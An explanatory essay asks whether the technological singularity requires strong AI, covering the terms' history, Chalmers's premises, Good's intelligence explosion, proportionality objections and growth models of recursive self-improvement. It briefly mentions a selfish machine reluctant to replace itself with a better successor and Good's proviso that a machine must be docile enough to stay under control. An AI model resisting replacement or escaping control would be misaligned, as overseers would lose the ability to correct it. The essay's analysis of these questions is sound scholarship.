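# Does the technological singularity require strong AI, and which abilities would trigger it?

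## What "singularity" and "strong AI" mean

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which progress keeps speeding itself up until people can no longer foresee or steer human affairs. Most writers who predict a singularity expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, and "strong AI" is a common name for the kind that would have to come first. Both terms have more than one meaning. Two people with the same views about machines can disagree about whether the singularity needs strong AI, because one uses "strong AI" to mean a computer with a mind and the other uses it to mean a computer that can do a person's job.

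### A word borrowed from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) gives the example of y = 1/x, where y grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density appears to become infinite.

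The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least to his friend Stanislaw Ulam's memory of him. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word may be his own. The sentence is about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

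Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later recalled that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists that piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond understanding. He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the setting intelligible.

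A decade later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the word only for change caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not consider a singularity. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

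Kurzweil popularized the word and loosened its meaning again. His Singularity is a future period, beginning in the mid-2040s, when technological change is fast and deep enough to transform human life permanently. It grows out of a long exponential trend across many technologies, during which people merge with their machines. He expected strong AI around 2029, about fifteen years earlier, so on his timetable strong AI precedes the singularity but does not immediately trigger it.

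### Loose, core and strict senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted this usage into three senses. In the loose sense, the singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which covers Ulam's sentence and most of what Kurzweil describes. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion, sketched by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, in which machines better than people at designing machines design better ones still, and so on. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite within a finite time. Chalmers reserves the word for the core sense.

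The strict sense sounds like mere exaggeration, but it has a definite mechanism. Suppose, with Chalmers, that a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can repeat the feat. The opening round takes two calendar years. The next machine thinks twice as fast, so its round takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

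2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n rounds, the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Their speed after t years is therefore 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed, which is Kurzweil's 1/x curve with the time remaining as x. After ten rounds, about a day and a half remains, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start. Infinitely many rounds take place before the fourth year ends.

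Nothing physical can follow that curve to infinity. Chalmers grants that finite energy alone would stop the growth, though perhaps only at a level far above the human one. Exponential growth, such as doubling every year, makes a quantity enormous but still finite on any given date. Kurzweil says explicitly that his growth rates stay finite too, and his singularity only looks like a rupture to people who have not kept up.

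The example also runs together two kinds of improvement that can occur separately, since a machine might get faster without getting any cleverer. Vinge called a human-level mind on fast hardware "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something beyond a higher clock speed, doubting that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. (His "strong" has nothing to do with strong AI.)

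Vinge's 1993 sense of "singularity" is close to Chalmers's core sense but not the same. Vinge uses the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and expects a runaway to follow, although elsewhere in the same paper he calls the runaway the essence of the singularity. He also allows that the new intelligence might not be a machine. It is clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for the mechanism and "singularity" for the period of unpredictable, self-accelerating change that it might produce.

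In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is false in the strict sense, because an exponential never reaches infinity, but defensible in the loose sense. Whether it is true in the core sense depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI that improves AI. That cannot be judged from the shape of the curve, because growing budgets can also produce an exponential.

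### A machine with a mind, or a machine that can do the work

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands, and that its program therefore explains human thought. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. His immediate target was a group of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his hamburger.

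In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols and gives answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. Searle holds that the man understands none of the Chinese. Whether or not his argument succeeds, a machine could perform perfectly and still not be strong AI in his sense.

Kurzweil uses "strong AI" differently, to mean "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence". Its opposite is narrow AI, which performs one specific function at human level or better. His distinction is about how general a system's abilities are, whereas Searle's is about whether the system has a mind or is only a tool. A system that produced first-rate physics and understood nothing would be strong AI only for Kurzweil, and a computer with the real but limited mind of a small child would be strong AI only for Searle. Kurzweil is also loose about the level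 required, since his definition requires exceeding people but his date of 2029 is for matching them. The difference matters little to him because he thinks a machine that matches the human range will quickly pass it.

The newer name for strong AI in the ability sense is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a reply to Kurzweil's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "strong AI" and "AGI" as keywords. Alongside Kurzweil's scenario, in which human-level AI arrives through emulation of the human brain, the paper describes one in which an AI quite unlike a human mind reaches human-level ability first, by acting in virtual worlds.

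The terms "strong AI" and "AGI" have no settled usage. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* associates strong AI with consciousness and distinguishes it from AGI, so a conscious system with the intelligence of an average person would be both strong AI and AGI. According to the same page, experts have no agreed definition of AGI. One reason is disagreement over which humans a machine must match. Chalmers sets the bar for human-level AI at the average person. Kurzweil asks whether human-level composing means composing like Beethoven or like an ordinary person, and expects machines to match the best humans. The choice matters for the singularity because a machine that was only average at everything would be a poor AI researcher.

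Superintelligence is well above either standard, because it means a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers sets the threshold at a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "AI+" for the stage in between, a machine more intelligent than any person, which is all that Vinge's singularity requires.

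Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, is the process that would move a machine up this scale. Humans may still do part of the work, and no program has to rewrite itself. In an intelligence explosion, the gains grow from round to round, but they can also fade if each round yields less than the one before.

### What it takes to start a fire

The word "require" needs the same care. Oxygen is a precondition for a fire, which cannot burn without it, but oxygen alone does not start one. Dry fuel, oxygen and a lit match held to the fuel are together sufficient. People usually call the match the trigger because it arrives last, but the trigger depends on what is already in place. In a furnace of hot coals starved of air, the trigger is the oxygen that enters when the door opens. A fire needs heat, but it does not need a match, since lightning can also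 ignite it.

Strong AI might be enough to trigger the singularity when other conditions are in place, though something else could trigger it instead. Or it might be necessary but not enough by itself. The best-known argument in this field concerns only sufficiency. In Chalmers's version, if there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent "defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Someone can accept this argument and still think that a lesser machine would also be enough, or that no machine is needed.

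With four senses of one term and two of the other, the question in the title splits into eight.

| Sense of "singularity" | Strong AI as a machine with a mind | Strong AI as human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: change too fast to predict | Must a computer have a mind before technology outruns prediction? | Must AI match people before technology outruns prediction? |
| Core: an intelligence explosion | Must a machine understand anything in order to design a better one? | Must AI match people at nearly everything before it can drive its own improvement? |
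| Strict: infinity in finite time | Could a machine's mind remove physical limits? | Could human-level AI remove physical limits? |
| Vinge's 1993 sense: greater-than-human intelligence | Must such an intelligence understand, as Searle uses the word? | Must it be a machine at all? |

The strict row can be set aside, since no kind of AI could break the laws of physics. The question is too easy for the loose row, since Ulam's friends could worry about runaway technology in the 1950s with no human-level machine in view. For Vinge's row, the answer depends largely on whether biology or networks could produce greater-than-human intelligence before AI does. That leaves the core row, where both questions are open. The question about ability matters most in practice, because researchers can measure what AI contributes to AI research. The question about minds causes the most confusion. Vinge thought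 that if Searle was right, there might never be a singularity. Chalmers, for the purposes of his argument, measures intelligence by behaviour alone, reasoning that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not anything understood them.

People who think that strong AI is needed, or that some part of it would be the spark, tend to have one of these conditions in mind:

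- The machine must have a mind, in the sense that it really understands or is conscious.
- It must know itself, at least well enough to see how it works and what to change.
- It must match people across nearly the whole range of intellectual work.
- It must be able to keep up an open-ended conversation on any subject.
- It must make useful discoveries, meaning results that are new and that somebody can build on.

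Papers have argued for and against the conditions about minds and breadth, while open dialogue and useful discovery appear more in informal remarks than in worked-out theories. Those two conditions need more precise definitions before anyone can test them. For dialogue, the closest to a developed position is Kurzweil's discussion of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He denies that passing the test would start the runaway process at once. "Useful" is even vaguer. A new antibiotic and a cheaper way to train AI models are both useful discoveries, but only the second directly helps build the next generation of machines.

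## The intelligence explosion argument and the ability it needs

The core sense of "singularity" goes back to I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after that, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

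Good's definition covers poetry, diplomacy and chess, but his argument depends only on the ability to design machines. A machine that designed machines better than any engineer would start the same process even if it wrote bad poetry. Good had set a lower bar earlier. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, quotes a 1959 version in which Good required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, without saying how good that was.

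*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach the level of a human baby. A small further increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. On this route, the first machine to design its successor is already a genius, so human-level ability comes before the explosion. But that order rests on Good's guesses about construction costs, and the explosion argument does not require it.

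The idea of a threshold is older, and it first applied to automata that build other automata, which von Neumann discussed in 1949 lectures also quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline. Von Neumann thought that below a critical size, each automaton can produce only simpler ones, and the line degenerates. Above that size, each can produce something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the same problem for present-day AI. It proposes self-reference, which is related to the self-knowledge condition, as the formal capacity that makes self-improvement compound instead of degenerating.

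In his paragraph, Good moves quickly from one better machine to an endless series of them. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better at AI research than the one before. A machine's ability to beat human designers guarantees one improved machine, but not that the improved machine can do the same again. Most of the dispute since Good has been about whether it can.

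### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rewrote the argument in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the step they rejected:

1. Human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Superintelligence is therefore on its way, and before too long.

Chalmers uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI++" for superintelligence, and "AI+" for the level in between. Every step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters". He deliberately sets generous time frames, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought the chance of it arriving before 2100 was more than one half.

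Defeaters stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would be only that "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", which nobody could deny.

Chalmers calls the first step the equivalence premise, since it promises a machine equivalent to people. He supports it mainly by the prospect of emulating the brain: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers demoted the evolutionary argument to a supporting role. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that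 intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Anyone able to wonder about it would still find themselves on one of the lucky planets, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that the process is easy. (Separate lines of intelligence, such as the octopus's, are better evidence.)

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both resisted the equivalence premise in the usual way, by arguing that the brain does something no computer can. Chalmers answers that his argument doesn't depend on ordinary computers. If brains use some exotic physical process, engineers could build devices that use it too. A nonphysical process that steers the brain and that nobody can copy would block the premise, but he sees little evidence for one.

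The extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI above human level. It relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate emulation only matches the original brain more closely, though emulated researchers on fast hardware might find a method that is. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. Someone who rejects the premise has to accept one of two possible coincidences, either that human intelligence is at or near a peak or that human skill at building minds stops exactly at the human level.

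The intelligence explosion depends on the amplification premise. Suppose AI₀ creates AI₁, the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and let δ (delta) be the gap in intelligence between them. AI₂ is then a machine that AI₁ builds and that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, and later machines are defined the same way. If every machine in the series builds the next, these gains will eventually add up to superintelligence.

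The assumption that there will always be a next machine rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. If the thesis is true, the best machine AI₁ can design is at least 10% better than the best machine people can design. People can design AI₁, so it can design a machine at least 10% better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine.

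### Steady gains and shrinking gains

A numerical example shows the difference the proportionality thesis makes. Suppose the starting system has an ability of 1 and superintelligence begins at 100. If every generation is 10% better than the last, ability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. If the gains halve each time instead (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), ability levels off at about 1.21, with nearly all of the improvement coming in the first four generations.

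| Generation | Each 10% better than the last | Each better by a flat 0.1 | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 5.90 | 1.21 |

A "fixed step" δ can mean a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. If each generation adds a flat 0.1 to a starting level of 1, the percentage gains shrink (10%, 9.1%, 8.3%…), but the total never levels off, and it reaches 100 after 990 generations. If each generation is instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the total reaches 100 after 49 generations. Chalmers suggests reading δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, which answers the objection that many small steps might never add up to a large one.

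The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the amplification premise using the pattern in the right-hand column. He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it improves on its builder by at least δ.

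The reply is correct, and McDermott's series no longer refutes the induction. But the claim that every machine will be able to build a next one is now a stronger claim, because "next" means better by a full δ. Chalmers accepts this. He wrote that the success of his arguments, and perhaps the prospects for a full singularity, may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of what he calls intelligence space. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on either.

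He can weaken the thesis a little. It needs to hold only for one family of systems that can keep producing more systems of the same family, and only for a limited number of generations. With gains of 10%, it has to hold for 49 generations.

His evidence that it would hold that long is suggestive at best. He says that small differences in design ability among people produce enormous differences in what they design: Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing, so the example shows that a slightly better designer can make a vastly better tool, while the thesis is about a better designer making a better designer. The philosopher Thorstad also objects, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, that such evidence is local, since it supports proportionality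 at some points when the argument needs it at every point.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that challenges the same step. In it, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that proportionality fails here, perhaps because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can pass on. A defender of Good's argument can reply that AI design has no such bottleneck, since designers can replace the hardware and the architecture as well as the lessons. That difference is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that the form of the argument does not establish.

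The thesis would also fail if there were a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, where nothing could behave more intelligently than by playing the game's perfect strategy, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by exhaustive search is infeasible in practice, so players could keep improving without ever reaching it. Hutter's preferred measure of general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, runs from zero to one and so has a ceiling too. He doubts that people are close to it but cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the top.

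Hutter's chess example also shows that whether progress looks explosive can depend on the scale. Suppose a program's ability is 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, on a scale where 1 is perfect play. That curve flattens out. Plotted as 1/(1 − ability), the same program scores 10, then 100, then 1,000, and its progress appears to explode. Hutter thinks the first scale gives the truer picture of chess. Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument works can be transformed into one on which it fails. A steeply rising curve therefore proves little unless we know how much of a difference each unit represents.

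### An explosion without intelligence

Arguments about scales would matter less if the reasoning did not depend on a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists and philosophers doubt exists. Chalmers restated it without one. In this version, which he titles "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", he needs only two abilities:

- G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in G brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
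- H is a capacity that people care about and that rises with G, in the sense that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. His example of G is programming ability. People can plausibly build a machine that programs better than they do, that machine can write a still better programmer, and so on. For H he suggests some specific reasoning ability, which might well improve as programming does.

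Chalmers states this precisely using G′ (G prime), the highest level of G in any system that a given system can create. The process takes off if G′ starts out greater than G and then grows at least in proportion to G. Suppose human programmers have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of at most 1.1, so their G′ is 1.1. The machine's G is 10% higher than theirs, so its G′ is also at least 10% higher, or at least 1.21. These numbers match the steady column in the table, but here G is programming ability instead of intelligence.

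The link between the ability that drives the process (G) and the ability that people care about (H) can be much looser. Chalmers imagines that a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows by 10% a generation, that would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. A weak correlation therefore delays the explosion in H without preventing it.

This restatement weakens the case that the singularity requires strong AI. The condition for takeoff compares a system's G with the G of what it can build, much like von Neumann's critical size. None of the conditions requires a mind, human-level performance at nearly everything, or a G in the human range. Chalmers noted that a system far below the human level in overall intelligence, but able to improve itself or design better successors, would by the same mechanism eventually reach AI, then AI+, then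 AI++. In principle, then, the explosion could begin before human-level AI and pass through it later.

He cautioned that the clearest known case of a system with this capacity is humanity itself, if it manages to build AI+, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it. Programming shows why the worry is reasonable. To write a better programmer, a machine might have to choose promising ideas, design experiments and recognise accidental results, as well as write code. If G includes all of these abilities, a machine with G might already be close to human-level breadth, and the argument would then need strong AI in the ability sense after all. The formal argument cannot settle this because it does not specify which abilities G contains.

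Ord lists some early cases in which AI did part of the work of AI research, such as finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helping to write the code for new AI systems. In such cases the system that has G is the research team together with its tools. That combination may well be able to build a better version of itself faster than the people or the tools could alone.

Chalmers summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Each term can fail. There may be no G worth having, because of a ceiling or diminishing returns. Or G may correlate with little of interest, so that programs become extremely good at writing programs but no better at curing diseases or making peace. He thinks G is more likely to correlate with the capacity to do science than with the capacity to be happy, and he doubts that wisdom tracks measured intelligence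 as well as calculation does. He adds that a brilliant designer might not be happy but might be good at designing happy systems.

Chalmers expects the obstacles to arise at manifestation, mostly because of motives. People may not want to build such machines or may forbid it. The measures Ord mentions include speed limits on monthly gains in capability, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. The machines may also be reluctant to build their successors. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it grow larger instead. Chalmers thinks a single AI+ that strongly wanted to build its successors could overcome such reluctance, but probably only if it was the first to arrive, since a later one would have to contend with other AI+ systems.

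### Faster, more numerous or more intelligent

The induction from AI₁ to AI₂ to AI₃ doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each took ten years, forty-nine generations would take nearly five centuries, too slow to count as an explosion. To get his "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. This brings in a different process, the speed explosion, in which faster computers let AI designers work faster and so design the next, faster computers sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out that idea in 1985. Either process could happen without the other.

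Hutter asked what each would look like to those who lived through it. He imagined a society of software minds, the insiders, running on increasingly powerful computers while biological people, the outsiders, watched. What the insiders would notice depends on how their society used the extra computing power.

If computing power sped up the whole virtual world evenly, minds and surroundings alike, the inhabitants' clocks would speed up along with their thoughts. They would notice a difference only by looking out at the physical world, which would appear to slow and finally almost stop. If the power were used to add inhabitants, no individual would become smarter, though the society as a whole might invent things faster. Hutter compares this society to an ant colony, which seems more intelligent than an ant, but adds that larger groups of people do not clearly make better decisions. If the power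 sped up only the minds, they would have longer to think about each observation and would probably decide better, up to some limit set by the information available to them.

Outsiders would see a speed-up and at first perhaps some growth in intelligence. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall steadily further behind. Eventually the activity would look like noise to them, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter therefore asked, if neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, "has one actually happened?"

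Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would know an explosion was happening, even if it were confined to a fixed amount of matter. It would still have effects outside that matter, insiders would find slower processes to compare themselves with, and new algorithms would change the character of their thinking as well as its speed. The restatement in terms of G and H also supports his view. Outsiders can check whether a cure works without following the reasoning that found it, so they could measure many of the abilities they care about long after the insiders' conversation had become unintelligible to them.

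More minds running faster might achieve much of what more intelligent minds would. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he puts it at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a copy of the whole project running 158 million times as fast would match that being, even if none of its members were cleverer than the original staff. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind would reach human insight just by running on faster hardware, but the project's members would already be capable of human insight and would only produce more of it.

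Many recent models of self-improvement describe growth in the amount of research labour. Ord explains that they start from AI that can do research as well as a person and let its computational efficiency rise, so that the same chips supply more and more researchers of the same quality. He calls this a "labour explosion". He considers it something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but adds that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. The ability that amplifies itself in these models is competence at AI research, which is much narrower than strong AI in the ability sense.

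### Sorting abilities into G, H or neither

Chalmers's categories G and H can be used to test any ability that might set off a singularity. An ability is a G if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. It is an H if it rises when some G rises but does not drive the process. An ability may also be neither.

Chess is an H but not a G. Better AI designers would produce better chess players, but a stronger chess engine is no better than a weaker one at writing chess engines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the best human players and could do nothing else. Finding faster ways to multiply matrices is harder to classify. It makes AI cheaper to train and so contributes to the process, but being good at it does not enable a program to build a better program for doing it. It is not a G on its own, though it could be one component of the research team's G. Teaching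 looks like a G but probably fails the proportionality requirement.

An ability that fails the test could still be necessary for the explosion. If no system could have G without understanding what it was doing, the explosion would require understanding, even though more understanding would do nothing by itself to build the next machine. So for any ability that turns out to be only an H, or neither a G nor an H, we also need to ask whether a system without it could have a G.

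## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

An ability can help improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. Programming tools, for example, have helped people write better programming tools for decades. Each improvement makes the next one easier to carry out, but the next one may also be harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the help from earlier improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ones.

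Most recent models of recursive self-improvement express this with a growth equation from economics:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of what the AI can do, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant and r is the returns parameter. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^r. With r = 1, the rate also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r above 1, each takes less time, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The graph of A then climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

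Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take anything from two years to a millennium:

| r | Length of each doubling | Ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the previous one | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
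| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years | 2 years |

At r = 0.5, feedback makes A rise 32 times as fast after ten doublings as it did at the start. But A is also 1,024 times as large, so its percentage growth rate has fallen to 1/32 of its initial value.

### Jones's two brakes

The economist Charles Jones gave two reasons why r might fall short of 1. In his 1995 equation, as Ord presents it, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, as well as on what they already know:

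dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 74% instead of 100%. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and reflects how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth in A that the same researchers can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles.

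With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth always fades. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population producing it had too.

An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Models of a labour explosion let A stand for the efficiency of the software and set L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing power. The product C × A is effective compute, the research work that the chips can supply. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

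dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If β is 1.2, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. The factors that slow progress are present in both cases, but in the first the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh them.

An accelerating loop may take a while to become obvious. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where λ exceeds β by 0.39, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, a gain of more than 350-fold, before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the first doubling took a year, the first 8.5 would take about 3.8 years, and the infinitely many after them would take another five months in total. This calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. In *Efficiency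 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where people keep some of the research tasks, the threshold for the returns parameter is still 1, but whether AI research crosses it also depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

The most doubtful step is the assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the research workforce, or nearly does, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) make in *Rebooting the Singularity*. A reader objected in a comment that AI copies are identical, whereas each new human colleague brings a different background, and that five chatbots do not produce ideas five times as good. One author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whom her company can duplicate. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and find new ones, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates.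 The reader granted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots.

Their disagreement could decide whether self-improvement speeds up or fades. Suppose research labour grows as A^γ, where γ (gamma) is 1 if copies count in full. Then r = 1 + γλ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 as before, r is 1.3 if γ is 1 but only 0.9 if γ is 0.5. By contrast, Solomonoff (1985) argued in an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that a machine with n times a person's capacity would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human colleagues have to put their thoughts into words.

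Measurements do not settle whether self-improvement would speed up or fade. One of the estimates of returns that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, after they corrected a misplaced decimal point. Such estimates usually give the ratio λ/β, which crosses 1 at the same point as r, so the interval covers both a fade and a sharp acceleration.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

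With the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is not true of every equation. If A instead grows at the rate A × log A, where log is the natural logarithm, doubling A more than doubles the rate of progress. Starting from 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite on every date.

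To tell the two kinds of growth apart, add up the time that each small step takes. If A rises at a rate f(A), a step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, and A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A log A, the total has no limit. Ord suggests that the second case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But even a little duplication or scarcity of ideas would push growth out of this narrow band, and if progress were continuous, Ord would regard the band as fairly unimportant.

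Progress in AI comes in rounds, though, because somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next one. Audio feedback also grows in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the howl gets louder at intervals of that length. Suppose each round of self-improvement adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule (r = 2) reaches infinity, but the version in rounds cannot, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, gives a finite total.

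If every round takes the same time, no rate of improvement can produce a singularity in the strict sense. The only way to get one is to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period, so the rounds have to become shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and populations, and proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

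- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up without limit.

Ord names the first requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anybody completes infinitely many steps. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. In that second case, A would grow slowly almost until the end, since a million rounds would add only about 14 to it.

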